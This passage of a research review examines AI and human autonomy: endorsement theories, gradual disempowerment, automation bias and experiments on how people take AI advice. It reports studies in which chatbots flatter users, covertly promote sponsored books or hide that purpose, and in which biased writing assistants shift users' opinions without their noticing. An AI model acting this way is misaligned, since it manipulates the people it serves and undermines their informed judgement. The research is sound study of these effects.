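If it is unclear from a close partnership who is in control, the person's own attitude might show it. Buijsman and colleagues describe autonomy as the ability to decide and act according to values that are significantly one's own. It requires competence, such as being able to plan and remember, and authenticity, meaning nobody has distorted or illegitimately influenced the person's values.

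Many philosophers explain authenticity by endorsement. For Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, roughly, authenticity depends on whether a person endorses her desires when she reflects on them. John Christman added the historical condition that she should also be able to accept a desire once she considers how she came to have it. Accounts like these allow a great deal of outside influence, as long as she would approve of it.

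A heart patient might read about two treatments, realise that she can't judge between them and ask her cardiologist to choose. She keeps the formal authority, since treatment needs her consent, but she has almost no effective control over the choice. She chose this doctor for his record, knows what she has handed over and can get a second opinion, so she endorses the arrangement and keeps her autonomy. If the doctor secretly receives a fee from the manufacturer of a device used in one of the treatments, she would probably withdraw that endorsement on finding out. Her endorsement should therefore apply to the process as it really is, not only as she pictures it.

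The test works less well for a manager who asks a chatbot to comment on her staff appraisals. At first she values bluntness and cuts the soft phrases it suggests. The chatbot keeps praising her gentler drafts, and after two years her old appraisals seem crude to her. She would sincerely say she endorses her new style, but the chatbot helped form the standard by which she judges it, so her approval cannot show that the change was her own.

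Her earlier self might have objected to the new style, but giving earlier selves a veto would rule out most education. A teenager might also object to the music he will love after five years with a good teacher. Christman's condition works better in this case. If she saw the full history of what the chatbot praised and how her drafts changed, and learned that its developer had tuned it to praise whatever kept customers coming back, she might disown the new style. But if her staff had improved faster after gentle appraisals, she would have a reason for the change that she could check without asking the chatbot.

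Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, predict an extreme version of this problem called "preference inversion", in which people who have come to depend on AI would experience that dependence as a preference rather than a lack. The prediction is theoretical, and users' contentment can't confirm or refute it, because people who are simply glad of the help would also say they were content. Seeing what users choose after working without the system for a few months would be more informative.

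### Beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of disempowerment meant to apply to real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. On this account, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. An exchange with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions.

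Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species actually live there. She might know the facts but give in to pressure without realising it and rank economic needs above protecting the forest, or the reverse. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and ask the AI to write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

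A person who defers is not necessarily disempowered, because she may still have accurate beliefs and act in line with her values. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give authority to someone else. Sharma and colleagues see more potential for harm where people defer without informed consent or adequate safeguards. They treat deskilling similarly. A sailor with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but not one she needs to see the world accurately or act on what she cares about. The woman with the forest comment could still have written an accurate one herself, so she was disempowered without losing any skill.

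By this definition, the heart patient is not disempowered as long as her doctor is honest and the treatment suits what she wants from life. The manager's case depends on what counts as her values. Sharma and colleagues mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations. If the manager always cared most about helping her staff improve, gentler appraisals might express that value better than blunt ones did. But if two years with the chatbot changed that principle too, the definition gives no independent way to tell which version is authentically hers.

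Disempowerment in this sense is also different from a loss of effective control. A loan officer who knows that she decides almost nothing, and who approves of the loans her bank makes, could have accurate beliefs and act in line with her values without controlling anything. A person who has been misinformed by an AI is disempowered even if her own judgement determines what she does. Finding one of these conditions therefore does not show that the other is present.

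### The argument from small steps

Sharma and colleagues add that small episodes can compound. Someone who acts on a distorted belief may end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and she makes her next decision in those circumstances. Over the years she could drift from what she values without noticing, much as people can "lose themselves" in a relationship.

The loan office could drift in the same way. The software first collects an applicant's records, then summarises them, and later adds a score and then a recommendation. The officer begins to open only the files it flags, and eventually approves the rest in batches. Each change saves time and looks harmless compared with the arrangement before it. If somebody had proposed the final arrangement on the first day, the bank might have refused.

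The argument works only if there is a fault in the comparisons. If each arrangement is better than the last by one complete and unchanging standard, then the final arrangement is better than the first, and the refusal would have been a mistake.

One possible fault is a habit of ignoring small losses. Suppose the bank objects to a change only if it lowers officers' accuracy on difficult loans by at least two percentage points. The bank then makes six changes, each of which lowers accuracy by 1.5 points and saves £2,000 a year. If every lost point costs £2,000 a year in bad loans, each change costs £3,000 a year to save £2,000. After six changes, accuracy has fallen by nine points and the bank is £6,000 a year worse off, although no single change was large enough for it to object.

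The standard may also shift, as the manager's did, so that people judge each step by criteria an earlier step helped to form. Or the steps may become hard to reverse. The bank can easily reverse its first change, but after the sixth it may have no officer left who can assess a loan from the original documents. Margondai and colleagues call the point at which taking a function back becomes hard the "surrender threshold". They accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but a doctor or pilot may need the skill before there is time to relearn it. Comparing only today's workload leaves out the value of being able to take the function back.

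Without such a fault, the argument is too broad, because it would apply to almost any long series of changes that people would have disliked at the start. Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and a navigator in 1950 might have refused to trust satellites. People refuse things out of habit or ignorance as well as good judgement, so a refusal at the start deserves no special weight.

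Margondai and colleagues reply that AI differs from writing and calculators in three ways. It can substitute for judgement, companies often design it to maximise engagement, and a personalised system learns about its user while she practises less. They concede that the last point doesn't apply to systems that retain nothing about their users. The point about judgement is the most important, because a person who has handed over her judgement is less able to notice a bad step. But this problem is not wholly new, since a loan officer who accepted a colleague's recommendation also relied on someone else's judgement. All three differences make a hidden loss more likely, but anyone who claims that one has occurred still has to identify a cost the comparisons left out, a standard that changed or a way back that is no longer available.

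### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the worry from individuals to whole societies. In Sharma and colleagues' summary of the argument, AI will become better at more kinds of work, including work that shapes culture, and will progressively displace people from economic and cultural roles. As economic and cultural systems come to depend less on people, people will be less able to keep them in line with human values. For example, a government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to listen to workers, and it would have less reason if most of its revenue came from a few companies running AI.

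Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could win by working faster or better, even if their work fits human values less well. For example, a bank that insists on reading every file may lose customers to one that approves loans in seconds. The slower bank's managers might see exactly what is happening and dislike it, but could not stop it by themselves. *Instrumental succession* describes a merger of humans and AI as already under way, on terms that a few powerful people and organisations are setting, often without enough deliberation or even awareness. In response, it argues for actively pursuing the merger.

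Sceptics can question whether people who lose their economic role also lose their power. Pensioners and shareholders have influence without working, and citizens do not lose the vote when they lose their jobs. A supporter of the thesis would answer that these rights have lasted partly because governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. States that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison, but political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less responsive to their citizens.

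Another objection is that AI systems that serve their users faithfully could help people notice the drift and organise against it. Competition would remain, however, because each bank could receive excellent advice and still fear being the first to act. Societies have sometimes solved such problems by law, as with child labour, so the outcome may depend on whether people act while institutions still need them.

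The thesis also needs a fair baseline, since institutions run entirely by people have often served human values badly. It is hard to test early. A fall in workers' share of national income would be consistent with the thesis, but older explanations such as foreign trade and weaker unions could also explain such a fall, and it would not show that citizens had lost influence over their government.

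## Experiments on monitoring machines and taking AI advice

It is hard to test early whether a whole society is losing influence to AI, but much easier to test what one person does when a machine she relies on makes a mistake. Psychologists have done this for more than thirty years. They usually plant the mistake themselves, so they know the right answer and can see who follows the machine instead. If they also have some participants work without the machine, they can estimate what the others would have decided alone.

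### Missed failures in simulated cockpits

The early experiments were about flying, where pilots increasingly watched a system do what they had once done by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people are bad at this kind of watching. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do several flight tasks at once while an automated system handled another. The volunteers missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the system was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. So they could spot the failures, but they paid less attention to a predictable system when they had other work. The study provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance.

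In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people with an automated aid miss things that people without one would catch. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press a button whenever they passed a point on the map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

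The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of them, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Psychologists call such misses errors of omission. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students made errors of commission by following them 65 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented these results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits but did not mention that students with the aid did better overall. They handled 88.7 of 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for the others. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the others on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If students had reacted the same way however often the aid failed, it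 would have helped on balance until it failed on about one event in five. That calculation counts every error equally, although missing an engine fire is more serious than missing a point on the map.

On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 94 per cent of the time. Students who felt that the aid had taken some of the responsibility off them made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid were no better at following the target with the joystick, so they do not seem to have made up for their inattention by using the time they saved on that task.

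### What training and experience changed

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine, but wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. This is a good reason not to rely on what people say about how they check machines.

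In a second experiment with the simulator, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a co-pilot made no difference to either kind of error, perhaps because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Printing the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions didn't help either. Students told only that they could check the aid followed 3.84 of its six wrong instructions on average. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, too small a difference to rule out chance. Explaining the two kinds of error and how people come to make them was the only remedy that clearly worked. Students given this explanation followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, but they made no fewer errors of omission.

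Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's explanation did reduce errors of commission by a third, but students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

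Parasuraman and Manzey trace both problems largely to attention. This explains why a pilot might shut down an engine without checking the other gauges better than it explains why a pilot would do so after seeing that they were normal. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a paper on the ethics of such cases, calls the first kind weak automation bias and the second strong. A clearer display might help the first pilot. Showing the second pilot the readings again would probably achieve little, because he had already seen them and given the machine's message more weight.

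### Cognitive surrender

A cockpit aid signals that a gauge is in the red zone, but a chatbot can give a complete answer and an argument for it, so its user may not have to think about the question. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but continues to reason about the problem. For example, working out how to solve a problem and then using a calculator for the sums is offloading, while pasting the problem into a chatbot and copying out the answer is surrender.

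Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each one person's attempt at one question. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempts people to give a particular wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to each question, with a short explanation.

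In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of questions correctly. People with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they adopted 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

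The 80 per cent figure makes the chatbot's influence look larger than it was. People working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, and the test is designed so that many of them give the same wrong answer as the chatbot. Many of those who followed its advice would therefore have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of its influence. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people consulted it, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 percentage points, from about 46 per cent to 19. That is still a very large effect, since wrong advice spoiled more than half of the answers that people would otherwise have got right.

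Shaw and Nave also tried to separate surrender from offloading. They looked only at cases where someone had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted adopting its answer as surrender (73.2 per cent) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7 per cent). In the remaining 7.1 per cent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong. These labels are questionable because they depend on whether people avoided a particular mistake, while surrender is defined by how much they thought. Someone who studied the chatbot's argument for five minutes and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. The method also cannot classify the cases where the chatbot was right, because people who checked carefully and people who copied without reading gave the same answer.

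### What deadlines and rewards changed

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per question, expecting them to rely on the chatbot more. The deadline lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, but people did not consult the chatbot more often. Under the deadline, those who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent of questions right when its answer was correct and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong.

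In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first and third experiments.

| | Without AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
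|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduced surrender. But the rewarded group was also much better at answering alone, so wrong advice lowered its score by about 19 points, compared with 12 for the other group. This difference may be chance, because each person answered only one question without AI. Still, the results are better evidence that rewards and feedback made people try harder than that they protected anyone from bad advice. The feedback also revealed that the chatbot was often wrong. Because people always received feedback and rewards together, the experiment cannot show which mattered.

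In the first two rows, access to the chatbot raised people's scores even though it was wrong about half the time. People with access got about 51 per cent of answers right in the first experiment, five points more than people without it, and the group without rewards in the third experiment gained seven points. Good advice helped more than bad advice hurt, partly because bad advice couldn't lower scores on questions people would have got wrong anyway. Based on the first experiment's figures, people would have done no worse with the chatbot if it had been right only a little over a third of the time.

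Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more lost more accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored well on a short reasoning test lost less.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people who don't know an answer decline to give one when they can ask an AI. In five experiments with 3,132 people, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

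In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent among people who could consult the chatbot. In a replication that used the chatbot's recorded answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The next three experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a correct answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining. In the last of these, the advice appeared automatically.

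| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

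Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, but that this effect would be smaller for people with AI. Instead, the effect was small and similar with and without AI. People with money at stake asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders) and gave more correct answers when AI was available. They would still have done better without AI. In that experiment, the average person with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while the average person without it lost about 3 cents.

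One experiment also asked people how confident they were. Without AI or money at stake, their average confidence was 30 out of 100, close to the 28 per cent of questions they got right. With AI, their average confidence was 76, but they got 10 per cent right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. This does not follow, because the participants did not know that the advice was wrong. Someone who has mostly had good answers from chatbots can reasonably expect another, and with these stakes answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above one half. A good source of information should also make people say "I don't know" less often.

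The fall in correct answers is more troubling. Without money at stake, their share fell from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent, so people must have given up answers they knew or could have reached. This is over-reliance, but it may have been reasonable. If a participant is 60 per cent sure she remembers the uniform and thinks the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, she should take its answer. Her mistake is overestimating the chatbot's accuracy, and she had no way of knowing from the experiment that it was weak on film costumes.

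Stronger models might have misled people less. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces how often people say "I don't know" by the same amount.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments with planted mistakes concentrate on cases where AI does harm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a fuller account by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The paper expresses each difference as a fraction of the typical spread in scores, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.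 People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same kind of advice for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

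In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have matched its accuracy, so any difference came from people overriding it. In every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, giving people the final decision helps least when they know little about the task.

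The losses are evidence of under-reliance, at least on balance, because the AI was more accurate than the people who departed from its judgments. They also show that these people had some effective control, since approving everything would have left the AI's score unchanged. People also gave GPT-4o's evidence too little weight in ChatBench.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but in the 171 results that included the AI's own score, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. But the pattern matches the one in their earlier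 analysis of older systems, which they did by hand. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average can be used to predict what will happen at a particular hospital or bank.

### Refusing the machine

People can also avoid AI before it can influence them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments on when people prefer AI to a human. According to MIT Sloan (2025), the business school where one of the researchers works, the analysis covered 163 studies and more than 80,000 people. It found that people tend to prefer AI if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not require personal treatment. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human. For example, people are happy to let AI forecast sales or estimate a painting's period, but patients often want a human doctor to look for skin cancer even when an AI is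 more accurate.

Whether such a patient is under-relying on AI depends on what she wants. If she cares only about an accurate diagnosis, she is choosing the worse option. But she may also want someone to consider her circumstances and answer her questions, which measures of diagnostic accuracy don't cover.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a separate analysis of research on consumers, covered 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion to AI. It concludes that this aversion changes quickly, varies with the context and often results from how researchers study it. Qin and colleagues' results also varied with the method: people were more favourable to AI in measures of attitudes than in measures of behaviour. The pilots with the false fire warning showed the opposite pattern, describing themselves as more cautious about the machine than they had been in practice.

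Aversion and over-reliance are easier to reconcile if choosing a source and using its answer are separate steps. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 people opened the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether it was right. The others opened it more than once and mostly followed its answers. An employer who displays a recommendation on every screen removes the first step, so workers who would never have asked for advice now see it before they decide. The last film experiment also displayed the advice automatically, and people gave even fewer correct answers than when they had to ask for it.

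### From planted mistakes to everyday harm

Researchers plant mistakes in an AI's answers because real ones are too rare to study efficiently. If an AI were wrong once in 1,000 answers, an experimenter would need a very large sample to learn how people react to its errors. With an AI that is wrong half the time, a few hundred people are enough. Such an experiment can show roughly how much a wrong answer changes what people decide. The harm in ordinary use also depends on how often the AI is wrong there, whether anyone else catches the error and how serious the consequences are.

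Suppose people treated a much better chatbot as they treated the one in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, rejecting about 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 7 per cent of its correct ones. If the chatbot were right 95 per cent of the time, in 1,000 consultations they would accept 40 wrong answers. They would reject 10 wrong answers and 69 correct ones, so almost seven out of eight rejections would be mistakes. Urging these people to be more sceptical could easily make their decisions worse, unless they also became better at telling which answers were wrong.

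Someone who cannot tell which of an AI's answers are wrong does best to follow it every time if it is a better judge than she is. She would then accept every planted mistake, so she would score zero in an experiment made up only of planted mistakes, despite following the best policy open to her. Shaw and Nave accept this point, and write that surrendering to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

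But people may not go on rejecting 20 per cent of wrong answers as AI improves. In the 1993 cockpit experiment, people with other work to do missed more failures when the system's reliability was steady. Someone who has had 500 good answers in a row may therefore be less likely to notice the next bad one than a volunteer whose chatbot was wrong every few minutes. On the other hand, volunteers answering trivia questions for small payments have less reason to be careful than a doctor treating a patient, and they usually have less knowledge for checking an answer.

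The difficulty of checking matters too. Skitka's students could have caught every error by looking at gauges and a map that were always accurate and already on the screen. Checking was so easy that it was a mistake to follow the aid without looking, even though it was right 94 per cent of the time. A loan officer who wonders whether her software is right about an applicant may have nothing comparable to look at, because no one will know the answer until the borrower repays or defaults.

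## Experiments that test whether people notice the influence

A loan officer who cannot check whether her software is right might still notice how much it affects her. But she could miss that the software is biased, for example that it scores self-employed applicants too low. She could also miss a change in her own view, such as doubting self-employed applicants more than she did a year ago. Or she may know that she has become stricter but attribute this to experience, when the software's scores caused it.

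People can notice that an AI's advice is slanted without realizing that their views have changed, or why. An officer who complains that the software is unfair to the self-employed, for example, may wrongly assume that she has corrected for the bias. Researchers can ask people whether advice seemed balanced, but to learn whether they know that their views changed, and why, researchers also need a record of their earlier views and a comparison group that never had the advice. That comparison usually gives only an average, which can show that an AI influenced a group but not which members it influenced, so a participant who denies any influence may be right.

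### Picking up a machine's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people learn a machine's bias as well as copy its answers. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people called 53 per cent of all the sets sad. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these answers, and it called 65 per cent of new sets sad. Inconsistent answers amplify this bias, because a network that finds little else to learn can improve its predictions by guessing the more common answer. When they trained the network on random labels, of which 53 per cent were "sad", it called every set sad.

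Another 50 people judged 300 sets with this network. They answered each one alone, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answer was "sad" 50.7 per cent of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4 per cent in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same set, so they had picked up its bias and were not just copying it.

People who saw other people's answers did not become more biased. They changed their minds in 11 per cent of disagreements, compared with 33 per cent for people who saw the network's answers. However, the human partners had called only 55 per cent of sets sad, so participants had less bias to learn from them. Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels, telling one group that the network's answers came from a person and another that people's answers came from an AI. Both groups called about 55 per cent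 of sets sad by the end. So people picked up the bias partly because the network's answers were more biased and partly because they believed an AI had given them.

The test of awareness used another task, in which 120 people watched 100 dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They did this alone and then with three algorithms in turn. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct figure, and the biased one overestimated it by 25 points on average. The noisy algorithm made errors of about the same size in both directions. People gave their own estimate and decided how much weight the algorithm should have in a joint answer before they saw its estimate.

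With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The noisy algorithm had no clear effect on bias or error. In follow-up experiments, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm and another 50 only with the accurate one. Over five blocks, the effects were larger (5.0 points of bias and 3.6 points of improvement) and grew with practice.

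Participants in the main experiment then rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. They rated the accurate algorithm about one point higher than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot found that the two had influenced them equally. These influences are hard to compare directly, because the biased algorithm shifted estimates in one direction while the accurate one reduced error. Glickman and Sharot compared them in two ways. One method divided each change by the person's starting value, but the starting biases were so close to zero that the ratios are unstable. The other, more convincing method measured how much each algorithm's effect on a person differed from the other two algorithms' effects on that person. A simpler comparison also suggests that the ratings did not match the actual influence, since people rated the biased and noisy algorithms as about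 equally influential, but only the biased one clearly changed their estimates.

The ratings may be more sensible than they look, because someone who deliberately gave the accurate algorithm more weight in the joint answers could truthfully say that it had influenced her responses more. The results show only that people underrated the biased algorithm's influence by comparison, and they may still have felt some influence from it. Glickman and Sharot report these ratings only for the algorithms in the dot task, so we don't know whether people would have noticed a human partner's influence any better.

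Their last experiment used the existing bias of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85 per cent of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. Fifty people viewed these images, three at a time, for a second and a half. When picking the most likely financial manager out of six faces, they chose a white man 32 per cent of the time before viewing the images and 38 per cent afterwards. Among 50 people who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28 to 27 per cent.

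### Suggestions that finish the sentence

An autocomplete tool is more directly involved in a person's thinking than an algorithm that shows its estimate next to hers, because its words can end up in her argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3 writing assistant with hidden instructions to favour one side. Afterwards, 35 per cent of those who wrote alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured it. The critical assistant shifted answers about as far the other way. Both effects were small, with a standardised effect size of about 0.2.

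Jakesch and colleagues measured awareness by asking people how much they agreed that the suggestions "were reasonable and balanced" and that the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument".

| | Said the suggestions were not balanced | Said the assistant had influenced them |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant shared their view | 10% | 34% |
| Assistant opposed their view | 30% | About 20% |

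People who disagreed with the assistant were three times as likely to notice its slant, but less likely to think it had affected them. Some may have been right that it hadn't, since they also accepted fewer of its suggestions.

Most users denied being influenced, but that doesn't prove that most were mistaken. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by ten percentage points, and at least a fifth of users said that an assistant had influenced them, so the users who said this could in principle include everyone whose opinion changed. The evidence that people missed the slant is stronger, because the assistant showed nearly all of them one-sided text. Judges found that 86 per cent of its complete sentences supported the intended view. But the description "reasonable and balanced" combines two judgements, and someone could find a one-sided argument reasonable.

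The same experiment suggests that people can also miss a change in their own view. Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had believed before it, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed people to it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier beliefs about equal, but the assistant's slant shifted the answers by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Some people had apparently projected their new opinion onto the past, and someone who misremembers her earlier opinion cannot notice that it has changed. The effect is small, and Jakesch and colleagues mention it only as a flaw in their measure.

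Several of the same researchers tested the idea on a larger scale in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which covers two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some were offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, written by GPT-3.5, which they could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote alone.

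A third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before they began to write. Their attitudes shifted less than those of people who used the autocomplete, so the arguments explain only part of the effect. Writing may add to the effect because people infer their opinions from what they write, or adjust their opinions to match it. It may also keep them thinking about one side's arguments. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among the 30 per cent or so who accepted no suggestions. But Williams-Ceci says that attitudes shifted "even including" those people, which could also describe an average that includes them, even if they shifted less than everyone else.

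In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions moved people away from the opinions they had given earlier, while those who wrote alone showed no such shift. Most people who saw biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. The half-point shift was much larger than the shift in the 2023 experiment, so it is harder to believe that nearly everyone who denied being influenced was right.

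### Warnings that failed and warnings that worked

If people are swayed because they don't notice the slant, telling them about it should weaken its influence. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in attitudes.

Warnings have failed in conversations too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61 per cent did, and only 22 per cent of these people reported noticing any bias. When the researchers added an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label on each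 promoted book, 56 per cent still chose one, and the difference could be due to chance. When they told the chatbot to hide its purpose, fewer people noticed bias (15 per cent), but fewer chose a sponsored book (41 per cent).

Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let people swap their book for a dollar. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third. With so little at stake, most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning about the influence they had missed.

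In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot always took their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less. The banner did not clearly make them less sure that they were right, or more willing to make up. This null result is weaker than the title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, but their results could not rule out a benefit of 0.19 on people's belief that they were right. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised advice, similarly found that people who recognised the AI's influence still changed their rankings.

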